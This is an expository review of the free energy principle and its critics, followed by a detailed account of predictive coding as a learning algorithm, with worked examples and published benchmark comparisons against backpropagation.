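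De Vries takes statistical independence to ensure that there is no direct influence, but his derivation needs to assume the two conditions separately. In *Self-orthogonalizing attractor neural networks emerging from the free energy principle*, Spisak and Friston (2025) instead state independence for whole paths through time. That version follows from the absence of direct influence if the noise sources are independent, but it is a different condition from independence at a single moment.

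The circulation that step 5 sets aside is also a problem, because it generally links the motion of the internal states to the gradients for other states, and the blanket does not remove these links. Some later papers assume the links are absent. Biehl and colleagues show that if the blanket also blocks direct influence, internal states can no longer respond directly to sensory states, nor external states to active ones. The variables form a chain from external to sensory to active to internal, which makes it doubtful that the "sensory" states should be called sensory.

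The most serious gap is between steps 5 and 6. In step 5, internal states reduce surprisal. Free energy is surprisal plus the divergence of q from the posterior, so reducing one ordinarily amounts to reducing the other only if the divergence stays constant as μ and a change. Friston inferred that the divergence must then be zero, and that internal states therefore encode the correct posterior. This doesn't follow, because a divergence of 5 nats at every value of μ also has zero gradient. Biehl and colleagues construct systems for which no suitable q exists, and others for which q exists but is arbitrarily far from the posterior.

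Later versions of the argument attach the belief to the most probable internal state given the blanket, not to the actual one. Biehl and colleagues accept that their counterexamples do not apply to these versions, but they doubt the interpretation. The most probable internal state depends only on o and a, so it cannot predict the environment better than the blanket does, and the actual internal state may be far from it at any given moment. Their critique also doesn't apply to agents designed to minimise free energy. An engineer can therefore set these disputes aside, but has to justify the choice of free energy on other grounds, such as how well it works.

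Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021), in *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, conclude that few systems meet the conditions, even among linear systems. In the example with four variables, too, the statistical blanket appears only at a few isolated values as a single coupling strength varies. Ramstead and Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima*, reply that Aguilera and colleagues misread the gradients and minima of surprisal and free energy. They concede that earlier papers were ambiguous about how the most probable state moves, and they credit the critique with improving the theory. Their reply does not make the conditions more common. Their rarity matters a good deal for the claim that the principle covers everything that persists, but much less for engineers, who can build systems to meet the conditions.

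Jelle Bruineberg and colleagues raise a philosophical objection to the blanket, distinguishing "Pearl blankets" from "Friston blankets". Judea Pearl introduced the Markov blanket as a feature of a statistical model, the set of variables that makes all others irrelevant for predicting a given one. In the free-energy literature it often means a physical boundary such as a cell membrane. Bruineberg and colleagues argue that moving from the first meaning to the second requires philosophical assumptions that the mathematics does not supply. In *On the Map-Territory Fallacy Fallacy*, Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and Friston (2022) answer the related charge that the principle confuses a map with its territory. They defend the principle as a way of modelling physical systems and regard the charge itself as a fallacy.

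If the blanket belongs to the model, the modeller decides where to draw it. De Vries illustrates this with a team of football-playing robots. Each player has a blanket made up of its own sensors and movements. The team also has a blanket, made up of the players' outward-facing sensors and actions, and signals between players count as internal to the team. In most software, the programmer has already drawn the boundary by defining the program's inputs and outputs.

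### A principle that applies to everything

*Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle* (Byrnes, 2023) argues that the principle would not help anyone find out how a brain works even if every one of these steps were repaired. Steven Byrnes, a physicist by training who studies brain-like AI, compares the principle to a mathematical theorem. A theorem adds nothing to its premises, so its value depends on whether it makes reasoning easier. Noether's theorem, which links symmetries in physics to conserved quantities, does make reasoning easier, because a physicist who tries to do without it ends up proving it again. Byrnes has yet to see a claim about the brain's algorithms that the free energy principle makes easier to discuss.

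The free energy principle applies to bacteria as well as people, and bacteria have no cortex. Byrnes therefore proposes testing any claim that the principle implies some behaviour by looking for a toy system that maintains itself without that behaviour. A thermostat and its heater sense the temperature and hold it steady, but they learn nothing. If the principle covers them, it cannot imply that a self-maintaining system learns, let alone that it learns by predictive coding.

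One can say that the thermostat "predicts" a constant temperature and switches on the heater to make the prediction come true. Byrnes asks what happens if the thermostat's spring sticks, or if two thermostats share one heater that runs only when both switch on. These questions are quick to answer if one thinks of the thermostat as a feedback controller, but harder if one thinks of it as making predictions.

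Byrnes also argues that one equation can cover both prediction and action even though a machine needs a different learning algorithm for each. When a prediction about the next observation fails, the learner can compute a full error gradient because the observation supplies the right answer. A failed action does not reveal which action would have succeeded, so the learner needs another method, such as reinforcement learning. The difference is smaller for an agent with a good world model, because it can use the model to work out what another action would have led to. But the agent must first acquire that model, and the equation does not specify how.

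Defenders of the principle accept that it is true by construction and value it for its generality. They argue that nobody knows what architecture future AI systems will have, and that a common language defining agents, goals and beliefs in physical terms would apply to all of them. They add that physicists do not consider it a flaw that Hamiltonian mechanics applies equally to atoms and stars. They also distinguish the principle from active inference, which makes further assumptions about preferences and plans and so could be wrong.

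The comparison with mechanics is fair, but it also supports Byrnes on the narrower question of algorithms. A physicist cannot predict anything from Hamilton's equations without supplying the Hamiltonian, a function that gives the energy of the particular system. Similarly, researchers cannot get a procedure from free energy without supplying a generative model and a good deal more. A common language may still help researchers compare agents, but Byrnes's argument rules out deriving a mechanism from that language alone.

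### What an engineer has to add

At least five choices stand between the principle and a program that runs.

| Choice | Some of the options | What the principle settles |
|---|---|---|
| Model class | Linear model, hidden Markov model, deep network | Nothing in advance, though free energy can rank the candidates |
| Variational family | Point estimate, Gaussian, mean field | Nothing |
| Optimiser | Coordinate ascent, backpropagated gradients, message passing | That free energy should go down, but not by which method |
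| Schedule | Number of inference steps per weight update, order of updates | Nothing |
| Preferences | A room temperature, a clean floor, a high score | That a persisting system tends towards its usual states, but not what a designer should want |

The choice of model class probably matters most. A natural system that persists has a steady-state density, which an observer could in theory measure. An unbuilt robot has none, so De Vries assumes for most of his argument that the practitioner writes the generative model. He hopes that agents will eventually choose the structure themselves, for example by deciding whether a model of a ball in flight needs a hidden variable for the wind. An agent could compare the two versions by their free energy and look for the data that best distinguish them. De Vries calls it "an open question" how to fit this selection into the message-passing methods he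 recommends.

Message passing shows how little the objective determines about the family and the optimiser. It works on a factor graph, which splits a joint distribution into factors that each involve only a few variables, and it computes beliefs by sending local results along the graph's connections. In De Vries's example with seven variables of ten values each, computing the belief about one variable by summing directly over the other six takes on the order of a million operations, while message passing takes a few hundred. The saving comes from the model's sparse structure. De Vries also reports a result by Senoz and colleagues that nearly all known message-passing algorithms minimise the same free energy under different local constraints. He sees this as an advantage, because an engineer can trade accuracy for computation at each node, but it also means that the objective alone does not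 determine which algorithm to use.

De Vries recommends scheduling updates by reactive message passing, in which a node updates only when the messages it receives have changed. Inference can then stop at any deadline and return its current beliefs. He argues that robots need this because their sensor data arrive late and their batteries run down. These are sensible engineering reasons, but the derivation assumes none of them. He also grants that results depend in practice on the graph, the schedule and the approximations, and he describes the engineering case for active inference as "largely unvalidated".

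The principle comes closest to supplying preferences, at least for organisms. An animal that has survived usually occupies the states it needs, so its steady-state density also describes its needs. A cleaning robot, however, may usually stand in a dirty room with an empty battery, so its designer has to specify in a preference prior that clean floors are better, or arrange for the robot to learn this from someone. De Vries argues that such a prior avoids a separate reward function, but a person still has to specify it. A further dispute, over expected free energy, is whether planning with these preferences follows from minimising VFE.

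### Attractor networks from first principles

Spisak and Friston present the best counter-example to the view that the free energy principle yields no algorithm. They derive from it both an inference rule and a learning rule for attractor networks, and say the result needs no "explicitly imposed learning and inference rules". An attractor network is a set of connected units whose activity settles into stable patterns, called attractors, which can serve as memories. The Hopfield network of 1982 is the classic example.

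Spisak and Friston apply the Markov blanket at two levels. The network as a whole has a blanket, and so does each unit within it. The signal that one unit sends is its own active state and also a sensory state of the unit that receives it. They then make three assumptions about the units:

1. The state σ_i of each unit lies between −1 and 1, with a probability density proportional to exp(b_i σ_i), where b_i is the unit's bias. Spisak and Friston justify this as the distribution with the highest entropy for a given mean and a finite range.
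2. Unit j sends unit i the signal J_ij σ_j, where J_ij is a weight, and this signal contains no noise.
3. Incoming signals add to the bias, so that the total evidence at unit i is θ_i = b_i + Σ_j J_ij σ_j.

The density of σ_i given all the other units is then proportional to exp(θ_i σ_i). Spisak and Friston note that up to this point they have used only the structure of the blankets, not the free energy principle. If the weights are symmetric, the formula already describes a Hopfield network with random, continuous states, which is a type of Boltzmann machine without hidden units.

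The principle enters with the inference rule. Spisak and Friston define a free energy for each unit and minimise it over every density between −1 and 1. Because they place no further restriction on q, the minimum is the exact conditional density, which the three assumptions had already supplied. The average state of the unit is

L(θ_i) = coth θ_i − 1/θ_i

This is the Langevin function, an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1. For the learning rule, they replace q with the unit's actual state and follow the gradient of the same free energy with respect to the weights:

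ΔJ_ij ∝ (σ_i − L(θ_i)) σ_j

The bracketed term is a prediction error, the difference between the unit's actual state and the state predicted from the rest of the network. Suppose a unit with no bias receives signals from two others, whose states are 1 and −0.5, through weights of 1 and 0.4. Then θ = 0.8 and the predicted state is 0.256. If an outside input holds the unit at 0.9, the error is 0.644. With a learning rate of 0.01, the first weight rises by 0.0064 and the second falls by 0.0032. The rule is local, like the wake-sleep rules, but it does not compare a phase with data to a phase without data, as the usual training of Boltzmann machines does.

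These are real algorithms, but their form depends mostly on the assumptions about the units. If we keep the principle but change the first assumption so that each unit can only be −1 or 1, the same steps give an average state of tanh θ_i, the standard rule for a Boltzmann machine. If each unit is Gaussian with a fixed variance, the average is a linear function of θ_i, and the network can no longer hold several separate attractors. The learning rule also has an older derivation. It reduces the free energy −ln p(σ_i | all other units), and in 1975 the statistician Julian Besag proposed fitting models by minimising the sum of such terms, a method known as maximum pseudo-likelihood.

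Spisak and Friston predict from the derivation that the network's attractors should become roughly orthogonal, meaning that they overlap as little as possible. This is because when a new pattern resembles one that the network already stores, the network predicts the shared part, and only the remainder changes the weights. The reduced overlap would let the network store more patterns and combine them to represent new ones. The simulations cover this prediction and several others.

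| Test | Units | Training data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two similar images | 25 | 2 images with a correlation of 0.77 | Attractors with a correlation of −0.19 |
| Handwritten digits | 64 | 10 images, one per digit | Removes noise from these images and, at suitable settings, from unseen digits |
| Sequence | 64 | 3 digits in a fixed order | Repeats the order without any input |
| Faces | 4,096 | 400 photographs of 40 people | Recovers faces from heavy noise |
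| Running time | 64 to 50,000 | Timing only | Time per step grows with the square of the number of units |

Spisak and Friston had to add a learning rate and an inverse temperature, which controls how random the units are. Their main result depends on the inverse temperature. On the digits, they ran 380 combinations of inverse temperature and input strength. With little randomness, the attractors copied the training images, and with a lot of randomness, only one attractor remained. Roughly orthogonal attractors appeared in between. Spisak and Friston also chose the update schedule. The larger tests update all units in parallel, which is faster but, as they state, not strictly equivalent to the unit-by-unit updates of the smaller tests.

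The largest network in the timing test has 50,000 units and 2.5 billion weights, comparable to a small language model. The test shows that the computation runs at that size, but not that the network learns anything useful. The largest network with a task is the one for faces, with about 16.8 million weights. It trained on all 400 photographs, so recovering a face from noise tests memory, not generalisation to new people. The classic estimate of a Hopfield network's capacity, about 0.14 patterns per unit, would allow 573 patterns in a network of this size, although that estimate is for random patterns and faces are much more alike. Spisak and Friston provide better evidence that orthogonal attractors help in a separate capacity test, where they stored substantially more patterns than the classic limit allows.

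Scaling the network to larger inputs is harder. Each pixel needs its own unit and each unit can connect to every other, so an image of one million pixels would need 10^12 weights. The network also has no hidden layers to build up features. None of the tests in the table compares its accuracy with that of a network trained by backpropagation. Spisak and Friston describe their learning rule as a form of predictive coding. Other researchers have developed predictive coding for networks with many layers, which can be compared directly with backpropagation.

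## Predictive coding as a learning algorithm

Predictive coding has come closer to competing with backpropagation than any other algorithm in the free-energy literature. Unlike Spisak and Friston's attractor rule, it trains networks with many hidden layers, so researchers can compare its accuracy and running time with backpropagation's on the same network and data.

In 1999 Rajesh Rao and Dana Ballard proposed a hierarchical model of the visual cortex, which Friston later recast as descent on free energy. In 2017 James Whittington and Rafal Bogacz reversed the direction of the model's predictions, so that they run from an image towards its label, and used it to train ordinary classifiers. Most later machine-learning work on predictive coding follows their version.

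### From free energy to squared errors

Pinchetti, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Predictive Coding Networks*, start from a stack of Gaussian layers. Let h_k be the activities of layer k. The model treats them as noisy versions of a prediction made from the layer before:

p(h_k | h_{k−1}) = N(h_k; f_k(h_{k−1}), σ_k² I)

The prediction f_k is usually a weighted sum of the previous layer's activities, passed through a simple nonlinear function. The joint probability of all the layers is a product of these terms, so its negative logarithm is a sum. As in Friston's version, q is a single point, here the current activities, so only the energy term of the free energy remains:

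F = ½ Σ_k π_k ‖ε_k‖² + constant, where ε_k = h_k − f_k(h_{k−1}) and π_k = 1/σ_k²

Here ε_k is the prediction error of layer k and π_k is its precision. *Towards the Training of Deeper Predictive Coding Neural Networks* (Qi, Forasassi and colleagues, 2025) notes that machine-learning researchers usually set all the precisions to 1.

The same formula applies to generative networks and classifiers. In a generative network, the last layer holds an image, and inference searches for the hidden causes that best explain it. In a classifier, the first layer holds the image and the last holds the label. The hidden layers are then steps between image and label rather than causes in the outside world, and F approximates the surprisal of the label given the image. Nearly all comparisons with backpropagation use classifiers, so they test the algorithm in a setting that differs from the one the free energy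 principle describes.

### A one-unit example

Suppose a hidden cause s has the prior N(0, 1), and we observe s plus noise of variance 1. The observation is 2. Leaving out constants,

F(s) = ½ s² + ½ (2 − s)²

The first error pulls s towards the prior mean of 0, and the second pulls it towards the observation. The gradient is s − (2 − s) = 2s − 2. Starting from s = 0 with a step size of 0.25, gradient descent moves s to 0.5, then 0.75, then 0.875. Every step halves the remaining distance to 1, which is the exact posterior mean. At that point both errors have size 1 and their pulls cancel. If the noise variance were 0.25, the second error would have a precision of 4 and s would settle at 1.6, closer to the observation.

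The step size matters even here. With a step of 1, s alternates between 0 and 2 forever, and with a larger step it diverges. The activity also does not encode the posterior's variance, which is ½. The variance can be computed from the curvature of F, as in the Laplace approximation, but the standard algorithm does not use it.

The unit can also learn if it predicts the observation as w·s, where w is a weight that starts at 1. Once s has settled, w changes in proportion to the remaining error times the activity s, both of which are 1 here. With a learning rate of 0.1, w rises to 1.1, and the next observation of 2 produces a smaller error.

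### The training steps

For a classifier, one round of training goes as follows:

1. Fix the first layer to the image and run an ordinary forward pass, which sets every layer to its predicted value. All errors are now zero.
2. Fix the last layer to the correct label. Now only the last layer has an error.
3. Relax the activities. With the weights fixed, move every hidden layer a small step down the gradient of F, and repeat this T times. With all precisions at 1, the step is Δh_k = −λ(ε_k − J_{k+1}ᵀ ε_{k+1}), where λ is the step size and J_{k+1} holds the derivatives of the next layer's prediction with respect to h_k.
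4. Update the weights. In a linear layer, the change in each weight is proportional to the error of the unit it leads to times the activity of the unit it comes from.

To classify a new image, the network needs only the forward pass, since with no label attached this already brings F to its minimum.

Backpropagation also begins with a forward pass, but it then keeps the activities fixed. A single backward pass computes each layer's error signal from the next layer's, δ_k = J_{k+1}ᵀ δ_{k+1}. In predictive coding, step 3 implies nearly the same equation once the activities stop changing, ε_k = J_{k+1}ᵀ ε_{k+1}. The two methods still compute different error signals, because relaxation moves the activities away from their forward-pass values and reduces the output error.

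Predictive coding is attractive mainly because its updates are local. A unit needs only its own error and those of the units it connects to. Once the activities have settled, all layers can update their weights at the same time, whereas backpropagation has to store the whole forward pass and then work through the layers in order. Predictive coding still has some biologically awkward features, since J_{k+1}ᵀ sends errors backwards through the same weights that carried the predictions forwards, though some variants relax this requirement.

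### When the updates equal backpropagation's

A linear network with two weights shows how large the difference can be. The input is 1, the first weight is 1 and the second is 2, so the hidden activity is 1 and the output is 2. The target is 3.

A linear network with one hidden unit has an input of 1, weights of 1 and 2, and a target of 3, so its output of 2 is too low by 1. Backpropagation changes the second weight in proportion to the output error times the hidden activity, 1 × 1 = 1. It changes the first weight in proportion to the output error times the second weight times the input, 1 × 2 × 1 = 2. Predictive coding first adjusts the hidden activity h to minimise ½(h − 1)² + ½(3 − 2h)². This gives h = 1.4 and leaves errors of 0.4 at the hidden unit and 0.2 at the output. The weight changes are then proportional to 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 for the first weight and 0.2 × 1.4 = 0.28 for the second.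 Both have the same sign as backpropagation's changes but are smaller, and the first is about 1.4 times the second instead of twice as large.

Whittington and Bogacz showed that predictive coding's weight changes approach those of backpropagation when the activities stay close to their forward-pass values. A weak teaching signal keeps them close. Nudging provides one by adding a small multiple β of the loss to F and letting the output move freely, instead of fixing it to the target. Dividing the resulting weight changes by β gives an estimate of backpropagation's gradient that becomes exact as β goes to zero. The centred scheme removes most of the remaining error by averaging the estimates from a nudge towards the target and a nudge away from it.

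In 2020, Beren Millidge, Alexander Tschantz and Christopher Buckley proved that predictive coding's errors converge to backpropagation's exact signals in any computation graph, including convolutional and recurrent networks, if all predictions and derivatives stay fixed at their forward-pass values during relaxation. Another group matched backpropagation exactly by updating each layer's weights at one particular moment of the relaxation.

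| Method | Hidden activity | Change in first weight | Change in second weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Predictive coding at equilibrium | 1.4 | 0.4 | 0.28 |
| Nudging, β = 0.01 | 1.019 | 1.90 | 0.97 |
| Centred nudging, β = ±0.01 | 1.019 and 0.979 | 2.01 | 1.00 |
| Fixed predictions | 3 | 2 | 1 |

In the last row, moving the hidden activity to 3 raises F from 0.5 to 6.5, whereas true relaxation lowers it to 0.1. The method with fixed predictions matches backpropagation exactly, but it gives up minimising F to do so.

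Some researchers regard the difference from backpropagation as an advantage. The network first finds activities that nearly solve the problem (a hidden activity of 1.4 would already give an output of 2.8), and the weights then learn to reproduce them. Yuhang Song and colleagues reported in 2024 that this order reduces interference between training signals, which helps when data arrive one at a time or tasks change. Innocenti's doctoral thesis, *Towards Scaling Deep Neural Networks with Predictive Coding* (2025), shows that relaxation implicitly uses the curvature of the loss, although every update is local and uses only first derivatives. In deep networks with small weights, the ordinary loss is nearly flat, so backpropagation starts slowly. Predictive coding can escape these flat regions faster, but Innocenti adds that researchers have not observed such advantages consistently.

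### Why signals fade with depth

At the start of relaxation, only the last layer has an error, and its effect travels back one layer per step. *ePC* (Goemaere, Oliviers and colleagues, 2025) shows that this effect shrinks along the way. Each step moves a layer's activity by only a fraction λ (typically 0.01 to 0.1) of its gradient, and the layer before it responds only to that small change. The first signal to arrive d layers back is therefore scaled by about λ^d. With λ = 0.1 and d = 8, this is 10⁻⁸, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds away when adding it to an activity near 1.

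In a linear network of 20 layers, the error signal took about 30 steps to travel back nine layers and nearly 100 to reach the first layer. If relaxation stops before the signal reaches them, the early layers learn nothing, even though the activities appear to have settled. Goemaere and colleagues also suspect that only images with a large output error, such as hard or mislabelled ones, produce a signal strong enough to reach the early layers, so different layers may learn from different parts of the data.

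Even after the signal has arrived everywhere, the activities can take a very long time to settle, because F becomes ill-conditioned, meaning that it is steep in some directions and almost flat in others. The steep directions limit the step size, which slows progress along the flat ones. The condition number, the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest, measures the problem. For a chain of single linear units whose weights all equal 1, it is 1 with one hidden unit, 48 with ten, and about 4,100 with a hundred. Even at the best possible step size, reducing the distance from equilibrium a hundredfold takes about 110 steps for ten hidden units and 9,500 for a hundred. Information spreads along the chain as heat spreads along a rod, so the settling time grows with the square of the length.

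Innocenti, Achour and Buckley (2025), in *μPC*, find the same pattern in realistic networks. The conditioning worsens with width and especially with depth, and worsens further during training. Residual networks, in which each layer adds a correction to its input, are affected most. Switching to Adam, a popular optimiser that adapts its step sizes, did not help.

### The benchmark of 2024

Until 2024, most groups tested predictive coding on tasks of their own choosing, usually small ones. Pinchetti and colleagues wrote a fast software library, tested a common set of networks and image datasets, and searched extensively for good settings. CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs in ten classes, and Tiny ImageNet contains 100,000 images of 64 by 64 pixels in 200 classes. The VGG networks are plain stacks of convolutional layers, and ResNet-18 is a residual network with 18 layers. The table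 gives the percentage of test images classified correctly. For standard predictive coding and for backpropagation, it lists the better result from two loss functions.

| Network | CIFAR-10: standard PC | best PC variant | backpropagation | Tiny ImageNet: standard PC | best PC variant | backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-5 | 88.0 | 89.5 | 89.4 | 41.3 | 46.4 | 44.9 |
| VGG-7 | 84.6 | 88.4 | 89.9 | 41.2 | 41.2 | 46.1 |
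| VGG-9 | 78.1 | 87.2 | 90.0 | 39.6 | 41.6 | 45.7 |
| ResNet-18 | 53.7 | 70.4 | 93.2 | 14.2 | 16.0 | 58.0 |

With five layers, predictive coding matches backpropagation on CIFAR-10 and slightly exceeds it on Tiny ImageNet. Its accuracy then falls as the network gets deeper, while backpropagation improves with ResNet-18 on both datasets. Predictive coding therefore clearly fails to scale by the definition used here, since a larger model makes the result worse. Most of the best scores come from nudging, the variant closest to backpropagation, although on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, a variant that updates the weights at every relaxation step does best.

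### Training deeper networks

Qi and colleagues measured how F divides among the layers of a ten-layer network and found orders of magnitude less in the early layers than near the output. Backpropagation spreads errors much more evenly. To correct the imbalance, they adjust the precisions, which most earlier work had left at 1. In their most successful schedule, a layer's precision jumps to 1/λ when the signal first reaches it, which cancels the shrinkage. They also change the weight update so that it combines the settled activities with predictions from the forward pass. With these changes, 15-layer convolutional networks reach accuracy comparable to backpropagation's on Tiny ImageNet. Precision comes from the free-energy account, but in that account the brain estimates precisions by minimising F, whereas Qi and colleagues set them by hand on a schedule. Their weight update also needs information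 from two different moments.

The μPC method addresses a simpler problem. In a deep network with the usual random weights, activations can vanish or explode during the forward pass, before relaxation begins. Backpropagation researchers solved this problem long ago, and μPC uses one of their solutions, a scaling recipe called Depth-μP. It draws all weights from a standard Gaussian and multiplies each layer's contribution by a fixed number: 1/√D for the first layer, 1/√(NL) for hidden layers and 1/N for the output, where D is the number of inputs, N the width and L the number of layers.

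For a residual network with 128 layers of 512 units, the scaling factor for hidden layers is 1/256, so each layer changes its input by roughly 9 per cent. With the usual scaling, each linear layer would about double the variance of the activities, and 128 doublings would multiply it by more than 10³⁸.

With this change, Innocenti and colleagues trained residual networks of up to 128 layers, far deeper than any earlier network trained with a local rule. The networks reached about 98 per cent accuracy on MNIST's handwritten digits in five passes through the data, and about 89 per cent on Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing images, in fewer than 15. Learning rates tuned on eight-layer networks also worked on 128-layer ones, which matters because predictive coding has two learning rates to tune.

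Training was stable in these experiments, but they do not yet show a benefit from depth. Standard predictive coding with three hidden layers had already scored 98.3 and 89.6 per cent on the same datasets in the benchmark of Pinchetti and colleagues. The energy also remains as badly conditioned as before. μPC appears to work because the forward pass now starts the activities close to equilibrium, although some relaxation is still necessary. The experiments used as many relaxation steps as there were hidden layers. With a single step, accuracy fell, more so in deeper networks.

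Goemaere and colleagues keep the objective but change the variables. Their method, ePC, adjusts the prediction errors directly and recomputes the activities from them in a forward pass, so every error affects the output at once and no signal has to travel slowly backwards through the layers. On the 20-layer linear network, ePC reached the same equilibrium as the standard method more than 100 times faster. On some deep nonlinear networks, the standard method needed over 100,000 steps. ResNet-18 trained with ePC reached 92.2 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 92.4 per cent for backpropagation.

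ePC gives up locality for this speed. At every relaxation step, it uses reverse-mode differentiation, the same backward sweep as backpropagation, to compute how each error affects the output. It can therefore never require less computation than backpropagation on the same machine. Goemaere and colleagues present it as a tool for simulating predictive coding quickly, and report that their search for good settings consistently selected ones that approximate backpropagation.

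In *Augmented Lagrangian Predictive Coding*, Seely and Gould (2026) of Sakana AI speed up the signal without a global sweep. They give every layer a second set of variables that sums the layer's prediction errors during relaxation and feeds the total back into the activities. In the two-weight example, the hidden activity moves away from 1 and then returns to it, while the running total settles at 2, which is exactly backpropagation's signal for the first weight. They prove that linear networks always behave this way when the step sizes are stable. The signal travels as a wave instead of diffusing, so the number of steps grows in proportion to the depth rather than to its square.

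Seely and Gould's method matches backpropagation on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST at every width from 8 to 128 units and every depth from 8 to 128 layers, using twice as many steps as layers. On ResNet-18 it performs better than standard predictive coding but worse than backpropagation, and it doubles the memory needed for activities. It also solves a different problem, because at convergence all the prediction errors are zero and the network follows the gradient of the ordinary loss. This removes the compromise between errors that defined the free-energy solution, and with it the compromise's possible benefits. Seely and Gould can recover part of those benefits by letting the running totals decay, but the method then agrees less closely with backpropagation.

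### ImageNet and transformers

*Training a Predictive Coding Network on ImageNet using Equilibrium Propagation* (Kerjan, Høier and Scellier, June 2026) reports the first result on full-size ImageNet, using a ten-layer VGG network and images of 224 by 224 pixels. ImageNet has 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, and most earlier work had stopped at Tiny ImageNet. Equilibrium propagation is the general method behind nudging, and it applies to any system that settles into an equilibrium.

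| Training method | Top-1 error | Top-5 error | Time on one A100 processor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive coding, centred nudging | 33.8% | 13.2% | 18 days |
| Predictive coding, one nudge of random sign | 34.7% | 14.0% | 10 days |
| Backpropagation | 32.4% | 12.2% | 36 hours |

Top-5 error is the share of images for which the correct class is not among the network's five best predictions. Predictive coding's top-5 error is within about one percentage point of backpropagation's and is lower than the 15.3 per cent of AlexNet, the network that started the deep-learning boom in 2012. Predictive coding takes 12 times as long as backpropagation, or nearly 7 times as long with the scheme that needs less computation. Kerjan and colleagues think that compiled code could reduce these times.

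Much of the improvement came from nudging the output instead of fixing it to the label, the traditional method. Nudging did clearly better on a version of ImageNet shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, although the two methods had performed alike on the easier CIFAR-100. One reason for its advantage is that it works with any loss function, including cross-entropy, the usual choice for classification. The theory also predicts the near-tie with backpropagation, because the gradients from nudging and backpropagation coincide for very small nudges.

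Kerjan and colleagues also tracked F during relaxation and found that it often rose. Their procedure looks for a point where the gradient of the nudged energy is zero. This point may be a saddle rather than a minimum, but equilibrium propagation only requires the gradient to be zero. So the largest predictive coding network in these comparisons learns from activities that do not, in general, minimise free energy. The result supports using the Gaussian energy function to compute gradients, but it gives little evidence that the function succeeds because free energy is minimised.

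There is much less evidence on transformers, the architecture behind current language models. In *On the Infinite Width and Depth Limits of Predictive Coding Networks*, Innocenti, Achour and Bogacz (2026) trained small 12-block transformers to predict the next character in Shakespeare's plays. They stopped after 100 weight updates because they wanted to compare gradients, not to obtain a useful model. Attention, which a transformer uses to relate words to one another, compares every pair of positions in a text, so it is not local even if the learning rule is.

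### The limit of wide networks

The main contribution of that paper, which appeared in February 2026, is a theory of what happens to predictive coding as networks grow. For linear networks with a single output, one can solve the relaxation exactly. At equilibrium, F equals the ordinary squared-error loss divided by a number that depends on the weights:

F* = loss / s, where s = 1 + Σ_{k=2}^{L} ‖W_L W_{L−1} … W_k‖²

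In the two-weight example, s is 1 + 2² = 5. The loss before relaxation is 0.5, and dividing it by s gives 0.1, the value of F at equilibrium. Predictive coding follows the gradient of this quotient, which is why its weight changes of 0.4 and 0.28 differ from backpropagation's in both size and ratio.

Innocenti and colleagues ask which ways of scaling the weights let a network train well as its width grows. They require that the activities neither vanish nor explode at the start, that the outputs change at a steady rate during training, and that the hidden layers learn instead of staying close to their random initial values. Among the scalings they consider, the same ones meet all three conditions for predictive coding and for backpropagation. The standard scaling in common software fails because the outputs explode as the network gets wider.

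Under any of the healthy scalings, s approaches 1. With one hidden layer of N units, the extra term is about 1/N, so a layer of 100 units gives s ≈ 1.01. In a deep residual network, the extra term and the relative difference between the two gradients both grow in proportion to L/N, the ratio of depth to width. Predictive coding at equilibrium therefore computes backpropagation's gradient if the width is much larger than the depth. A network with 100 layers of 10,000 units has a ratio of 0.01. The 128-layer μPC networks had 512 units per layer, so their ratio was 0.25, which is too large to meet this condition.

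The proof covers only linear networks whose activities have fully settled, but experiments with nonlinear networks agree with it. Residual networks, ten-layer convolutional networks on ImageNet and the small transformers all had nearly identical gradients under predictive coding and backpropagation once they were much wider than deep. The deepest models needed up to 100,000 relaxation steps for each weight update. The theory leaves open whether some scaling outside the family it covers would keep predictive coding stable and different from backpropagation.

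### A slower backpropagation or a local one

Because of this convergence, a wide predictive coding network on ordinary hardware takes many relaxation steps to compute a gradient that backpropagation computes in one backward pass. Innocenti and colleagues cite an estimate that predictive coding runs about as fast as backpropagation on graphics processors when the number of steps equals the number of layers. The ImageNet experiment used ten steps for ten layers and was still 7 to 12 times slower, so the estimate looks optimistic for current code. The convergence also reduces predictive coding's special advantages. Innocenti and colleagues write that faster escape from flat regions is the only regime in which predictive coding has shown a potential benefit over backpropagation, and that this regime becomes unstable as networks grow in width and depth. Their judgement does not cover the reported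 gains in continual learning, but those gains also depend on activities moving away from their forward-pass values, and this movement affects the gradients less and less as networks widen.

The same theorem is encouraging for neuroscience. Backpropagation works extremely well, but most researchers doubt that neurons could carry it out, because each weight needs information from distant layers. Predictive coding computes the same gradient with a local procedure, under a condition that the brain may satisfy. In support, Innocenti and colleagues cite the brain's 5,000 to 10,000 synapses per neuron and only six cortical layers. The comparison is loose, since cortical layers are not successive stages of processing like the layers of a deep network. Neural activity would also still need time to settle before each synaptic change.

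Comparisons with the brain give mixed support to the classical algorithm. Gütlin, Auksztulewicz and Doerig (2026), in *Local learning is all you need*, trained networks on video, with each level learning to predict its own future input and no gradient passing between levels. They compared the networks' internal responses with brain scans of people looking at 515 photographs. Their main model matched the scans better than two leading vision networks in 7 of 14 comparisons and never did significantly worse. Unlike the classical algorithm, it has no relaxation phase, and its loss trains it to tell correct predictions from wrong ones. Two variants that subtract predictions from inputs, as Rao and Ballard proposed, matched the scans less well than the leading networks in 21 of 28 comparisons. Local prediction therefore looks promising as an account of the visual cortex, but Gaussian error units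 look less so.

The engineering case for a local rule depends on new hardware. In an analog circuit whose physics minimises F, the activities would settle without thousands of simulated steps, and all weights could then change at once. Backpropagation is hard to run on such devices because its backward pass must match the forward computation precisely, and analog components are noisy. Innocenti's thesis concludes that predictive coding needs more expressive architectures and hardware designed together with the algorithm to compete at scale.

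Nobody has built such a circuit for predictive coding, according to Goemaere and colleagues. Researchers have used equilibrium propagation to train networks of resistors, memristors (components whose resistance serves as a stored weight) and other physical systems, but only at very small scales. Kerjan and colleagues consider it unclear whether hardware could implement the energy function of predictive coding efficiently. Digital experiments also give chip designers little guidance, because the networks usually perform best when stopped far from equilibrium, whereas a physical circuit would continue until it reached equilibrium.

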